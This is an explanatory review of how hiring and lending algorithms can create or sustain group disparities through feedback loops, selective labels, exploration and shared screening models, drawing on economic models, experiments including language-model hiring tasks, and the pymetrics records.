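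### Data, outcomes and knowledge of the odds

Liu and colleagues assume that the institution has unlimited data. In the example market, this assumption matters most near the tipping point. Suppose 30% of a group is qualified and the employer estimates that share from 100 randomly chosen people. The estimate has about a 30% chance of falling below 27.6%, which would send the group to the low point. With 1,000 people, the chance is about 5%.

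Small samples can also free a group from lock-in. If each refit uses 100 new people, a group at 20% has about a 3% chance per refit of looking good enough to cross the tipping point, so it would escape after about 29 refits on average. A group at 60% has only about a 0.5% chance of falling back, which would happen if the sample looked so good that the threshold became too lenient. With 1,000 people per refit, the group at 20% would almost never escape. Larger samples protect a group from an unlucky start, but they also make an existing lock-in much harder to escape.

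The amount of data may depend on past hiring. *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, by Baek and Makhdoumi, models a firm that gets better at judging applicants from groups it has recently hired from. The firm's initial skill at evaluating each group therefore has a critical effect on long-term outcomes.

Liu and colleagues also assume that the institution learns everyone's outcome, and they acknowledge selective labels as a limitation. In the runs above, learning everyone's outcome did not prevent the lock-in, because the low group really had trained less.

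The third assumption is that applicants know how often the current rule accepts qualified and unqualified people like them, which they need to know to decide whether to train. Liu and colleagues assume that people learn this by watching how others in their group fare. If everyone in the example market underestimated the gain from training by a fifth, a group at the high point would expect a gain of 0.384 instead of 0.48. The people whose training costs 0.4 would stop training, and the group would fall to 20% even though its threshold was favourable.

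Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, note that a workforce changes slowly, as new workers train under current hiring policies and older ones retire. Suppose only a tenth of the applicants in the example market are replaced between refits. A group that starts at 30% then reaches 33% after one refit and about 50% after ten, on its way to 60%. A group that starts at 25% falls to 20% just as gradually. The end points are the same as before, but an employer who looked at only a few refits would see small changes and might conclude that the model had little effect on who trains.

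## 2018 to 2026: models that learn only from the people they accept

The retraining examples above assume that the employer learns every applicant's outcome, but real employers and lenders usually learn outcomes only for the people they accept (selective labels). A gap between identical groups can then last even if nobody's skills change.

### A low estimate that nothing contradicts

Suppose skills in the example market are fixed, so that 60% of each group is qualified whatever employers do. An employer has the right figure for one group but believes nobody in the other is qualified. It hires no one from that group and collects no data on it, so the estimate stays at zero however often the employer refits its model. This false belief is self-confirming in Fudenberg and Levine's sense, and it costs the employer 36 in profit per 100 applicants.

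A smaller mistake shows up in the data on hires. If the employer believes that 20% of the second group is qualified, it requires a score of 0.8 and hires 23 of every 100 applicants from that group, compared with 65 of every 100 from the other group, which needs only 0.4. The employer expects 69% of its hires from the second group to be qualified, but 93% are, compared with 78% in the other group. The required score is clearly too high, because even an applicant who scores exactly 0.8 has an 86% chance of being qualified, and the employer would profit from hiring anyone whose chance is above 50%.

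When low expectations have lowered a group's skills, as in Coate and Loury's model, the same threshold gives the 69% that the employer expects. Records of past hires can therefore help distinguish a false belief from a self-fulfilling one. A single employer can also profit by correcting a false belief. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would raise its profit on the second group from 20 to 36 per 100 applicants, without anyone having to train.

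But the more an employer underestimates a group, the less evidence it gets against its belief. An employer that expects only 5% of the group to be qualified sets the threshold at 0.95 and hires about 6 of every 100 applicants. It expects 67% of those hires to succeed, and 98% do. If only 50 people from the group apply, though, it will hire about three, and all three would succeed 30% of the time even if its belief were right.

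### What the model learns to predict

Whether retraining makes use of a surprisingly high success rate depends on what the model predicts.

Suppose the employer predicts success from the scores of past hires. Among people in the second group who score 0.9, 93% succeed, which is odds of 13.5 to 1. A score of 0.9 is nine times as common among qualified people as among unqualified ones. Dividing 13.5 by nine gives odds of 1.5 to 1 for the group as a whole, which means 60% are qualified. A model that uses the right formula can recover this true rate from high scorers alone, and a single refit will lower the threshold to 0.4. A more flexible model that assumes no formula has no basis for estimating success at scores below 0.8, because the employer has never hired anyone who scored that low. The threshold will then stay where it is if the employer hires only at scores for which it has evidence.

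A model that predicts who was hired, rather than who did the job well, will reproduce the threshold of 0.8 no matter how well the hires performed. The pymetrics classifiers worked roughly this way, because they learned to distinguish a client's current employees from random profiles.

Recording rejected applicants as failures has a similar effect. Of every 100 applicants from the second group, the employer hires 21.6 who are qualified. It would therefore estimate the group's qualification rate at about 22%, close to the 20% it believed at the start. If it set the next threshold from that estimate and kept repeating the process, the estimate would rise slowly but never exceed one third.

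So far, the employer has gone by the score alone. Human recruiters also react to things that nobody records, such as an applicant's manner in an interview. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that, as a result, a model that learns from the people a prejudiced recruiter accepted may favour the group the recruiter was prejudiced against.

Suppose Black and white applicants have identical CVs. In both groups, a third make a poor impression in the interview, a third a fair one and a third a good one, and they would succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, respectively. The recruiter hires white applicants who make a fair or good impression, but only those Black applicants who make a good one. The data scientist knows each applicant's CV and race, but not the impression they made.

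| What the model predicts | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Success among people hired | 60% | 70% |
| Whether the recruiter hires the person | 67% | 33% |
| Success, counting everyone rejected as a failure | 40% | 23% |
| True success rate of all applicants | 50% | 50% |

Only the first row favours Black applicants. The few whom the recruiter hired were exceptionally good, and the model generalises this to everyone in their group. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal and prove that, as the recruiter's prejudice grows, such a model's predictions for the disadvantaged group rise or stay the same. Models trained in the other two ways reproduce the prejudice.

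The main example is police searches. Officers who are prejudiced against Black pedestrians search them on weaker suspicion and so find contraband less often, and a model fitted to the results rates Black pedestrians as a lower risk. By the same reasoning, a model fitted to the performance of past hires may underrate a group that the recruiter favoured.

Bias reversal requires a fair measure of performance. If supervisors give Black employees unfairly low ratings, the advantage may disappear. It may also disappear when the model is retrained. If the employer in the example starts hiring from both groups on CVs alone, new hires will succeed 50% of the time whatever their race, and a model refitted to them will rate the groups equally.

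Jin (2022), in *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, compares a model fitted to the performance of past hires with one that copies past hiring decisions. The more prejudiced the old recruiter was, the more the performance model overrates the disadvantaged group, and the more unqualified people the firm hires. Jin proves that the two models are equally profitable at exactly one level of prejudice. Above that level, copying is more profitable. If these were the only two models available, firms with the most prejudiced records would therefore have a financial reason to carry the prejudice forward.

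### Firms that share their records

One employer's false belief does limited harm if applicants can go to others with different experience. In *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, Komiyama and Noda consider firms that all learn from the same records and so make the same mistakes. Each firm in turn hires one worker. In the simplest version, a worker has one recorded characteristic x, and

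skill = x × θ + noise

Firms do not know θ, so they estimate it by regression from the records of everyone hired so far. They estimate it separately for each group because the same record, such as a recommendation letter, might mean different things in different groups, although θ is actually the same for both. After some initial hires from each group, every firm picks the candidate with the highest estimated skill.

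If the first few minority hires happen to do badly, the minority's estimated θ will be too low. This mistake tends to correct itself if every firm chooses between one majority candidate and one minority candidate. Sometimes the majority candidate looks poor, so the firm hires the minority candidate and all firms get a new record to learn from. Komiyama and Noda measure "regret", the total skill that firms lose by not hiring the best candidate each time. In this balanced case, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of firms, so the average loss per hire shrinks towards zero.

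Such openings become rare when each job has many majority candidates. With ten, the chance that all are below average is 1 in 1,024, so this would happen about once in a market of 1,000 firms. Komiyama and Noda prove that when the number of majority candidates exceeds the base-2 logarithm of the number of firms (about 10 for 1,000 firms), there is a substantial chance that no firm hires from the minority again after the initial hires. Expected regret then grows in proportion to the number of firms. In their simulations, which had two minority candidates for each job, permanent exclusion was rare with two majority candidates and became more common with 10, 30 and 100.

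The model therefore explains why a minority would suffer rather than the majority. A single regression for everyone would prevent the mistake, but its predictions would be inaccurate if records really did mean different things in different groups.

Skills are fixed in this model. Komiyama and Noda point out that if workers could choose whether to train, the underrated group would have less reason to do so. A belief that arose by chance would then start to come true.

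### Ratings that steer attention

Shared records can also keep outcomes unequal between two identical groups when nobody has a false belief. Che, Kim and Zhong (2019), in *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets*, model an online platform where buyers look for sellers, such as freelancers. Each seller's quality is high or low and occasionally switches. The platform rates each seller good or bad, and each sale gives it a chance to correct a rating that has become wrong. Buyers see a seller's group and current rating, but not past ratings.

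Suppose buyers pay more attention to well-rated sellers from group 1 than to equally well-rated sellers from group 2. The sellers from group 1 make more sales, so the platform is quicker to downgrade those whose quality has slipped. A good rating then becomes better evidence of quality in group 1 than in group 2, which justifies the extra attention. In a steady state,

share of well-rated sellers who are high quality = (δ + ψα) / (2δ + ψα)

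where δ is the rate at which quality switches, ψ is the rate at which a well-rated seller makes sales, and α is the chance that a sale corrects a wrong rating. Suppose quality switches once a year on average and a sale corrects a wrong rating half the time. If well-rated sellers make 16 sales a year in group 1 and four in group 2, the shares are 90% and 75%. Buyers face more competition for sellers from group 1, but are more likely to get a good one.

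This doesn't happen among badly rated sellers. If buyers give them more attention, the high-quality ones soon earn better ratings, and those who remain badly rated are worse on average. With the same figures, 25% of badly rated sellers are high quality if they make four sales a year, but only 10% if they make 16, so buyers have no reason to keep giving them extra attention. The groups therefore differ only in how much a good rating helps a seller. Che and colleagues see a parallel in Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's experiment with fictitious job applications, in which a better CV raised the number of callbacks more for applicants with white-sounding names.

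There is always an equilibrium in which buyers treat the groups equally, but it may be unstable. The unequal equilibrium exists only if buyers and sellers find each other easily and ratings correct themselves at a moderate speed. Improving a platform could therefore create discrimination. The paper is a preliminary draft with no empirical test of its own, and Che and colleagues acknowledge some evidence that ratings reduce discrimination.

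### Experiments with identical groups

In the models so far, a group gets shut out because of bad early results or a lack of attention. A group can also be shut out because employers had good early results with another group. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, tested this in two online experiments with a total of 2,404 people. In each of 40 rounds, players in the imaginary Toma City chose someone from one of four invented groups to help with a small business. A helpful person earned the player a point, worth one cent. In the main condition, people from every group helped 90% of the time.

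A sensible strategy is to choose each group with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. Suppose a player starts by assuming that any rate of helping is equally likely, so the expected rate for each group is 50%. If the Reku help once, their expected rate rises to 67%, and if they help a second time, it rises to 75%, while the other groups stay at 50%. The player will probably choose the Reku again. Because the Reku nearly always help, the player may never learn that the other groups are just as good.

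In the larger experiment, with 2,005 participants, players chose their favourite group about 20 times and their least favourite about 6 times. Afterwards they estimated how often each group would help. Their average estimates, from the best-rated group to the worst, were 84%, 72%, 62% and 52%. Players whom the program paired with each group ten times gave estimates of 90%, 84%, 77% and 68%. Ranking each player's estimates inevitably produces some spread, so the effect of free choice is the 10-point difference between the two spreads, which were 32 and 22 points. The smaller experiment found a difference of 27 points, with spreads of 44 and 17.

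Bai and colleagues also had some players only watch another player's choices and results. These observers' estimates were spread slightly more widely than those of the players who chose, so seeing the lopsided sample was enough to create the false impression. When the groups did differ, players mostly found the best one and judged the groups more accurately, though they still misjudged the groups they had rarely chosen.

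Players who stuck with one group lost nothing, because the others were no better, so they had no reason to explore. Only the groups they ignored were harmed. The game resembles the night watchman's job in the model Onuchic describes. The employer in that model would rather learn from good news, as in scientific research.

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a hiring version of the game. The model advised the mayor of Toma City on filling 40 jobs, from lawyer to dishwasher. For each job it picked one of four applicants, one from each of four villages, and then learned whether the choice succeeded. People from all four villages were equally good at every job. Nobody retrained the model between decisions, but the conversation contained the results of its earlier decisions.

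The models tended to assign each village to its own kind of job. This tendency was stronger than in human participants, and it was stronger in newer and larger models. Wu and colleagues suggest that a more capable model generalizes more strongly from a few early results. For example, if a villager has just done well as a banker, it picks someone from the same village for the next job in finance.

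The success rate strongly affected how GPT-4o assigned people to jobs. When only 10% of choices succeeded, its assignments were close to random, presumably because repeated failures kept it trying other villages. Each job's success rate was then set to GPT-4o's own estimate of the share of people who could do it (6% to 87%). Sorting was measured on an index that rises as groups are sorted into separate kinds of jobs. GPT-4o scored 0.82 when it answered directly and 0.60 when it reasoned first, both well above the score for random assignment.

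More information about the applicants also helped, especially if it was relevant. In a similar task about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by an average of 0.70, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42.

The most effective remedy was to reward exploration. The mayor now gave a bonus of 1/(1 + n) for each hire, where n is the number of people from the same village whom the model had already placed in that type of job. The bonus was 1 for the first such hire, 1/2 for the second and 1/3 for the third, on top of the point for a successful choice. Almost all the models then spread jobs more evenly than random assignment would, and more evenly than people who received the same bonus, but Gemini remained biased. Asking the models to be fair, or telling them that the city valued diversity, helped much less.

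These figures come from the paper's first version, which tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet that stronger ones have since replaced. In the abstract of the July 2026 revision, Wu and colleagues still report that rewarding exploration robustly reduces the sorting. Variety doesn't reduce the number of good hires in this game because the villages are equally able. Wu and colleagues note that if success rates did differ, for instance because of education, the bonus could lead to fewer good hires.

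### What exploring costs

A more selective way to explore is to favour candidates the employer knows little about. An "upper confidence bound" rule ranks people by how good they might plausibly be, rather than by the best single estimate. For example, one applicant might have an estimated 20% chance of success, give or take 5 points, and another an estimated 15% chance, give or take 15. An ordinary model would rank the first applicant higher, but the upper confidence bound rule ranks the second higher because their chance might be as high as 30%, compared with 25% for the first. As the employer gathers data on people similar to the second applicant, the margin of error shrinks, and so does the boost it gives them in the ranking.

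A firm that hires only occasionally has little reason to follow such a rule, because it bears the risk while later firms get most of the benefit. Komiyama and Noda therefore propose a subsidy equal to the candidate's margin of uncertainty. This prevents permanent exclusion in their model, but the total subsidy grows roughly with the square root of the number of firms. If the government stops paying once there are enough data on a group, the total barely grows, and firms still learn because the normal variety among candidates by then ensures that some members of the group get hired.

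They also study the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate. In this version of the model, each firm interviews two finalists and learns something extra about both. If interviews are informative enough, minority finalists are hired often enough to correct the false estimate. But even after the estimate is corrected, the rule can keep a firm from interviewing its two best candidates, because when most candidates belong to the majority, the second-best of them is often better than the best minority candidate. In the simulations, applying the rule for only the first 100 hires led to better hiring than keeping it permanently.

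*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) tested an upper confidence bound rule on 88,666 real applications that a Fortune 500 company received between 2016 and 2019 for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their CVs, and only a tenth of the interviews led to a hire. The paper compared the recruiters' choices with those of two models that estimated an applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed. The ordinary model selected applicants with the highest estimates, and the exploring model selected those with the highest upper bounds on that chance. Both updated their data as they selected applicants.

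| | Recruiters | Ordinary model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected for interview | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Share of those selected whom the firm would hire | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. The exploring model produced about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the ordinary model, but it still found far more successful candidates than the recruiters did. The ordinary model's choices had the highest success rate, so the results do not show that it was wrong about the people it passed over. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and sex from the data, the exploring model still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had.

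The study used past records rather than a live trial, so it too had selective labels, with interview results only for the people the firm's recruiters had chosen. Li and colleagues estimated the rest from similar applicants who did get an interview, which works if recruiters had no important information missing from the data. There was some evidence for this, because the firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random and the people strict recruiters selected did no better than those lenient recruiters selected.

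Success here means getting and accepting a job offer, so the measure would include any prejudice among the interviewers. The researchers also had data on performance ratings and promotions for a small number of employees. Both models' scores seemed to predict these better than the scores of a model that imitated the recruiters.

### Estimating what rejected borrowers would have done

Lenders have the same problem, and they call estimating the missing outcomes "reject inference". A lender can predict how each rejected applicant would have behaved and treat the prediction as data. It can also give extra weight to accepted borrowers who resemble rejected applicants. If it approves one in ten applicants of a certain kind, each approved borrower also represents nine rejected ones. Neither approach is reliable for kinds of applicants the lender never approves, because it has no similar borrowers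 to learn from.

Predictions for rejected applicants can create a gap between groups that does not exist. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, show that when a lender combines real and predicted outcomes to compare repayment rates,

measured gap = true gap + (r₁e₁ − r₀e₀)

where r is the share of a group that the lender rejects and e is the average error in its predictions for those people. Suppose 60% of both groups would repay, and the lender underestimates rejected applicants by 20 percentage points in both. If it rejects 70% of one group and 20% of the other, it will calculate repayment rates of 46% and 56%. Equal errors have produced a gap of 10 points because the lender relies on predictions more for one group.

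Leaving out rejected applicants can be even more misleading. A common fairness standard requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan in every group. Every accepted applicant has a loan, so the gap measured among them is always zero.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a method that makes lending decisions partly at random and trains two models together. One sets each applicant's chance of getting a loan, and the other predicts how those who are turned down would have done. The training penalises the first model for a measured gap and for rejecting people who are too unlike anyone it has accepted, since predictions for them would be unreliable. The second penalty pushes the lender to keep accepting some applicants unlike its past borrowers.

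They tested the method in a simulation that took its starting distribution of credit scores from real data. A borrower's score rises one step after repaying a loan, falls one step after a default, and stays the same after a rejection. The lender starts with resources of 1,000. The gap in the table is the difference between two groups in the chance that someone who would repay gets a loan.

| Method | Gap | Lender's resources |
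|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| Three methods with fairness limits, measured on accepted applicants only | 0.30 to 0.41 | 1,627 to 1,630 |
| Fairness method that knows everyone's outcome | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| New method | 0.03 | 1,246 |
| New method, but always rejecting the least promising applicants | 0.05 | 1,326 |

The three methods that relied on accepted applicants were about as unfair as profit maximisation, as one would expect if their measured gap was always zero. The new method nearly removed the true gap, but the lender gained about 60% less than under profit maximisation. The reduction was smaller when the lender could reject the least promising applicants outright. Exploration can also hurt borrowers, since those who default end up with a lower score than if the lender had refused them.

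The method was less successful in a simulation of a preparatory course for a Brazilian school exam, where the aim was to equalise the two groups' pass rates. It reduced the gap to 0.12, compared with 0.15 when the decision-maker considered only its own reward. No method reached the target of 0.05. Pass rates depended mostly on how well prepared the students were at the start, and decisions about the course could do little to change that.

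## 2021 to 2026: many employers, one screening model

A single employer that underestimates a group has little effect on whether its members train, because they can expect to meet many other employers. In the example market, at least half the employers had to act together to lift a group from the low point, and the same arithmetic works in reverse. Suppose that 60% of a group is qualified and that each worker applies to one employer picked at random. If a share h of employers are harsh, wrongly requiring a score of 0.8 instead of 0.4, then

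expected gain from training = 0.48 − 0.16h

If one employer in a hundred is harsh, the gain from training is 0.478 and nobody changes their plans. Once more than half are harsh, the gain falls below 0.4. People whose training costs 0.4 then stop training, and the qualified share of the group drops to 20%.

At that point the harsh employers turn out to be right, because their threshold is now more profitable. This gives the remaining employers a reason to become harsh too.

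Now suppose each screening model has a 10% chance of containing this mistake. If a hundred employers each build their own model, about ten will be harsh, and there is almost no chance that more than half will be. If all hundred buy the same model, there is a 10% chance that all of them will be harsh. The expected number of harsh employers is ten in both cases, but the shared model is far more likely to change who trains.

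Monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models. A vendor with less than half of the example market could not tip the group on its own, but real vendors can be larger than that, at least among big companies. Bommasani and colleagues cite a report that more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used HireVue as of May 2023, though clients of one vendor don't necessarily use the same model.

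Workers also lose second chances when employers share a model. If a worker in the example market applies to two employers that use the same score and threshold, both give the same answer. If each employer tests the worker separately, a worker who scores badly at one can still score well at the other. The table shows the gain from training in each case.

| Threshold at every employer | One application | Two applications, shared score | Two applications, separate scores |
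|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

When employers test applicants separately, a second application makes training worthwhile for the middle group even if every employer is harsh. If employers are lenient, it has the opposite effect, because an untrained worker's chance of at least one offer rises from 36% to 59%.

### A more accurate model and worse hiring

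In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop of identical plants, and the usual worry about shared algorithms was that they too would all fail together when conditions changed.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. Under fairly general conditions, there is provably some level of accuracy at which both firms choose the algorithm even though they would hire better people, on average, if neither did.

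An invented case shows how this can happen. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking is correct 50% of the time and the algorithm's is correct 53% of the time. Otherwise, each ranking is random. If both firms use their own rankings, the two hires are worth 12.71 in total. If both use the algorithm, they are worth 12.65. Yet each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does. The total is lower when both use the algorithm because they share its mistakes, whereas a firm with its own ranking may spot a good candidate the other has missed.

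The loss here is only about half a percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much firms can lose by following shared advice in a hiring market, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that setting. If firms all interview the top scorers on a shared list, they compete for the same few people, and every applicant gets the same answer from every firm. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that results can improve drastically when firms account for this.

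These models measure the quality of the people hired and do not divide applicants into groups, so a small average loss in quality is weak evidence of who gets left out.

### Who gets left out

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that one employer's arbitrary rule does not normally wrong the people it rejects. A manager who interviews only applicants with purple shoelaces is foolish, but the people rejected can apply elsewhere. If every employer applies the same rule, it shuts the same people out of every job, and Creel and Hellman think that exclusion on this scale needs a justification that an arbitrary rule can't provide.

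A model can pick up such a rule by accident. If the few graduates of one college in the training data all happened to be bad employees, a model might learn to reject everyone from that college, and competing vendors' models trained on the same data might do the same. A check for race or sex discrimination could miss this, because the excluded people might not belong to a legally protected group.

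Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that a shared algorithm does not increase the number of people without work. With two jobs and three candidates, one candidate is left out however the firms rank them. If the rankings are random, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out, whether or not the firms share a ranking.

How sharing an algorithm affects groups depends on how biased the available algorithms are. If every algorithm ranks all the members of some group last, employers who share one are sure to shut out a group when there are few enough jobs, while employers who use several might not. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one can't shut out a whole group, but a mix of algorithms could do so by chance. Hedden and Raghavan see no obvious reason to think either case is more realistic.

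Their objection applies to an assumption in the calculation above, that there is a job for everyone worth hiring. Under that assumption, a harsh rule reduces the total number of jobs filled. If the number of jobs were fixed, the places that one group lost would go to the other. But the first group could still stop training, because its decision depends on how much better its trained members do than its untrained ones. The gap between groups could therefore grow while the number of unemployed people stayed the same.

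Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that monoculture always affects effort in the same way. If a shared algorithm rejects an applicant, they can't simply try a firm with different tastes, but a good algorithm would respond to new qualifications. Separate algorithms reward people for sending more applications, which is easier for those with time and money. A single algorithm may be easier to game, meaning that applicants raise their scores without becoming better at the job. Employers could make this harder by averaging many algorithms into one.

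They give more weight to the objection that a shared algorithm explores less because it tends to favour familiar kinds of candidates. This matters for models that learn only from the people they accept. If employers use different models, one employer may hire from a neglected group and produce the records that would correct the other models.

### The pymetrics records

Bommasani and colleagues were the first to observe how real hiring algorithms treated the same applicants at different employers. Their records from pymetrics cover about 3.4 million applicants to 156 employers in 11 industries.

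In a few cases, employers shared a model. The researchers found 42 models used by more than one company, although very few applicants were screened by the same model twice. More often, employers had separate models that relied on the same information. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and the vendor reused an applicant's results for 330 days. A client influenced its model mainly by choosing current employees as examples, so two clients that chose similar employees would probably have models that favoured similar applicants.

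The vendor tried to remove bias from each model. Even so, adverse impact reached more people than the number of affected positions suggests:

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group who applied to at least one of them | 30.7% | 18.5% |
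| Extra recommendations if those positions had treated the group like the most selected one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

A quarter of applications is well below the half needed to tip the example market, which also uses a much harsher rule. But that threshold depends on invented training costs, so it is not a safety limit for real markets.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation from the software. Among those who applied to ten, 4% got none. If each application had an independent 41.8% chance of rejection, the average across positions, these shares would be about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline that accounted for each position's own rejection rate, and the observed share was higher than that baseline for every number of applications.

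Only 522 applicants applied to exactly ten positions, so 4% is about 21 people. The result for four applications is more reliable because it covers 35,712 applicants.

Some of this agreement could occur without a shared vendor, since employers who judged applicants separately would still tend to reject the same weak ones. The researchers compared this with an experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants who heard back from nobody was close to what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the extra agreement may be distinctive of centralised algorithmic screening.

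Differences in applicant quality weaken the comparison. Kline and his colleagues designed their applications to be about equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in quality that would lead separate employers to agree. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of their applicants' quality, so they can't tell how much of the agreement came from the shared vendor.

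The researchers could, however, find out what would have happened if people had applied more widely, because the software gives the same answer whenever it gets the same data. They took a random sample of applicants and obtained results for 939 of them from 495 models. Even the least successful person got a recommendation from 52 models, so nobody in the sample was shut out of the whole system.

But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers limited each applicant to models that had assessed someone with whom the applicant shared a model. This gave the average applicant 145 models to choose from, compared with the 1.23 that had actually assessed them. Applicants then had to try 25 models to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent.

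About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, and the researchers tested a position only if at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They expect they undercounted the people and positions affected. The ratios could also be wrong in either direction if people who report their race differ from those who don't.

The records also come from a single vendor and stop in 2022. The vendor's games may work differently from software that reads CVs. The records contain the software's recommendations but not employers' final decisions, so a recommended applicant may not even have been interviewed.

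### Different language models, similar choices

Employers that buy screening models from different companies may still get similar ratings of applicants. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models from five companies rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. They simulated markets in which each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview when each firm used a randomly chosen language model, compared with about 0.3% if 20 firms each picked a quarter of applicants at random.

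Some of those applicants were probably a poor fit for the job. But the models also made similar mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

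Kim and colleagues also simulated a market with a fixed number of jobs, where the results were closer to Hedden and Raghavan's view. When all firms used the same model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because the few applicants it favoured had several offers to choose from. But sending 30 applications instead of one made a person only about twice as likely to find a job when firms shared a model, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random.

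Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tried to find when in training models come to agree. They tested two versions of one model from each of ten providers, including Google, Alibaba and Mistral. The "base" version was trained only on large amounts of text, and the "post-trained" version was then trained further to make it a useful assistant. Each model chose which of two applicants to interview for jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, sex or age.

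Post-training made the models' choices much more similar, mostly because the models gave more weight to qualifications. It also made them 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose an older applicant, and eight of the ten models shifted in this direction. The changes for race and sex were smaller and came largely from a few models.

Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. About 1% of applicants would be excluded if each model decided by independent coin toss, and about half if the models agreed perfectly. The base models excluded 5.6% of applicants and the post-trained models excluded 17.3%. Among the post-trained models, the rate averaged 20.1% for applicants whose graduation year suggested they were 45 or older and 14.5% for those who seemed 35 or younger.

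The ten models thus shared a bias that applicants could not avoid by sending more applications. The size of the bias is uncertain, partly because the overall exclusion rate depends on how an employer uses the model. When the researchers asked the models to rate one applicant at a time, the post-trained models excluded between 47% and 55% of each group, and older applicants still did worse. The profiles were also much shorter than real CVs, and the models were small enough to run on a single chip, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

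### What would complete the loop

Both the pymetrics records and the ten-provider experiment show correlated exclusion, in which people rejected by one model are unusually likely to be rejected by others. In the example market, correlated exclusion lowers a group's skills only because workers know their odds and respond to them. Neither study tested whether excluded groups train less. Most pymetrics applicants would have had to learn their odds from other people's experience, since 84% applied to only one position that used the software.

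The effect of retraining is also untested. Bommasani and colleagues did not measure whether gaps grew after a client hired on the software's advice and the vendor refitted the model to the new staff. In Bone and colleagues' experiment, post-training means further training on other material, not on the results of the model's own hiring decisions. To test this effect, researchers would need to follow the same employers through several refits, with records of who applied, who was hired and how well those hired did the job.

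## What evidence shows about the response to screening

In Coate and Loury's model, employers' low expectations of a group come true only if the group's members respond by training less. Researchers have looked for this response in national data on skills and wages, in workplaces and in laboratory markets. The national data, mostly on Black and white Americans, fit the model least well.

### Skill and pay among Black Americans

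The example market gives two testable predictions. When one group is at the low point and the other at the high point, equally skilled members of the two groups should do very differently, and the reward for skill should be smaller in the low group.

In *The Role of Premarket Factors in Black-White Wage Differences*, Neal and Johnson (1996) compared the wages of young Black and white Americans with the same score on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, a test of basic verbal and mathematical skills. Participants in a national survey had taken the test in 1980, whether or not they were interested in the military. Neal and Johnson used only those who were 18 or younger at the time, because few of them had started full-time work or college. Employers therefore could not have affected their scores directly.

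Ten years later, Black men earned about 22% less per hour than white men of the same age, but only about 7% less than white men who also had the same score. Black women earned about 17% less than white women of the same age, but about 4% more than white women who also had the same score, though the 4% difference was not statistically significant. Neal and Johnson concluded that the wage gap came mostly from the obstacles Black children face in acquiring skills. Differences in family background accounted for about a third of the gap in scores.

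These results don't rule out the economists' loop, because employers' expectations might have caused the gap in scores. *Labor Market Discrimination and Racial Differences in Premarket Factors* (Carneiro, Heckman and Masterov, 2003) reports the objection that minority children and their parents may expect unfair rewards for skill and so invest less in it. Neal and Johnson found that a higher score raised Black workers' wages at least as much as white workers', which is evidence against this objection. If families judged the rewards correctly, Black families had no reason to invest less.

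Lang and Manove (2006), in *Education and Labor-Market Discrimination*, point out a weakness in this argument. People tend to invest in skill until further investment is no longer worthwhile, so the return can look the same in two groups even if one of them faces worse terms. Suppose that successive units of study add 12%, 10%, 8% and 6% to a white student's pay, but 10%, 8%, 6% and 4% to a Black student's. If everyone stops when the next unit would add less than 8%, white students take three units and Black students take two. The last unit adds 8% in both groups, which hides the discrimination that led Black students to study less.

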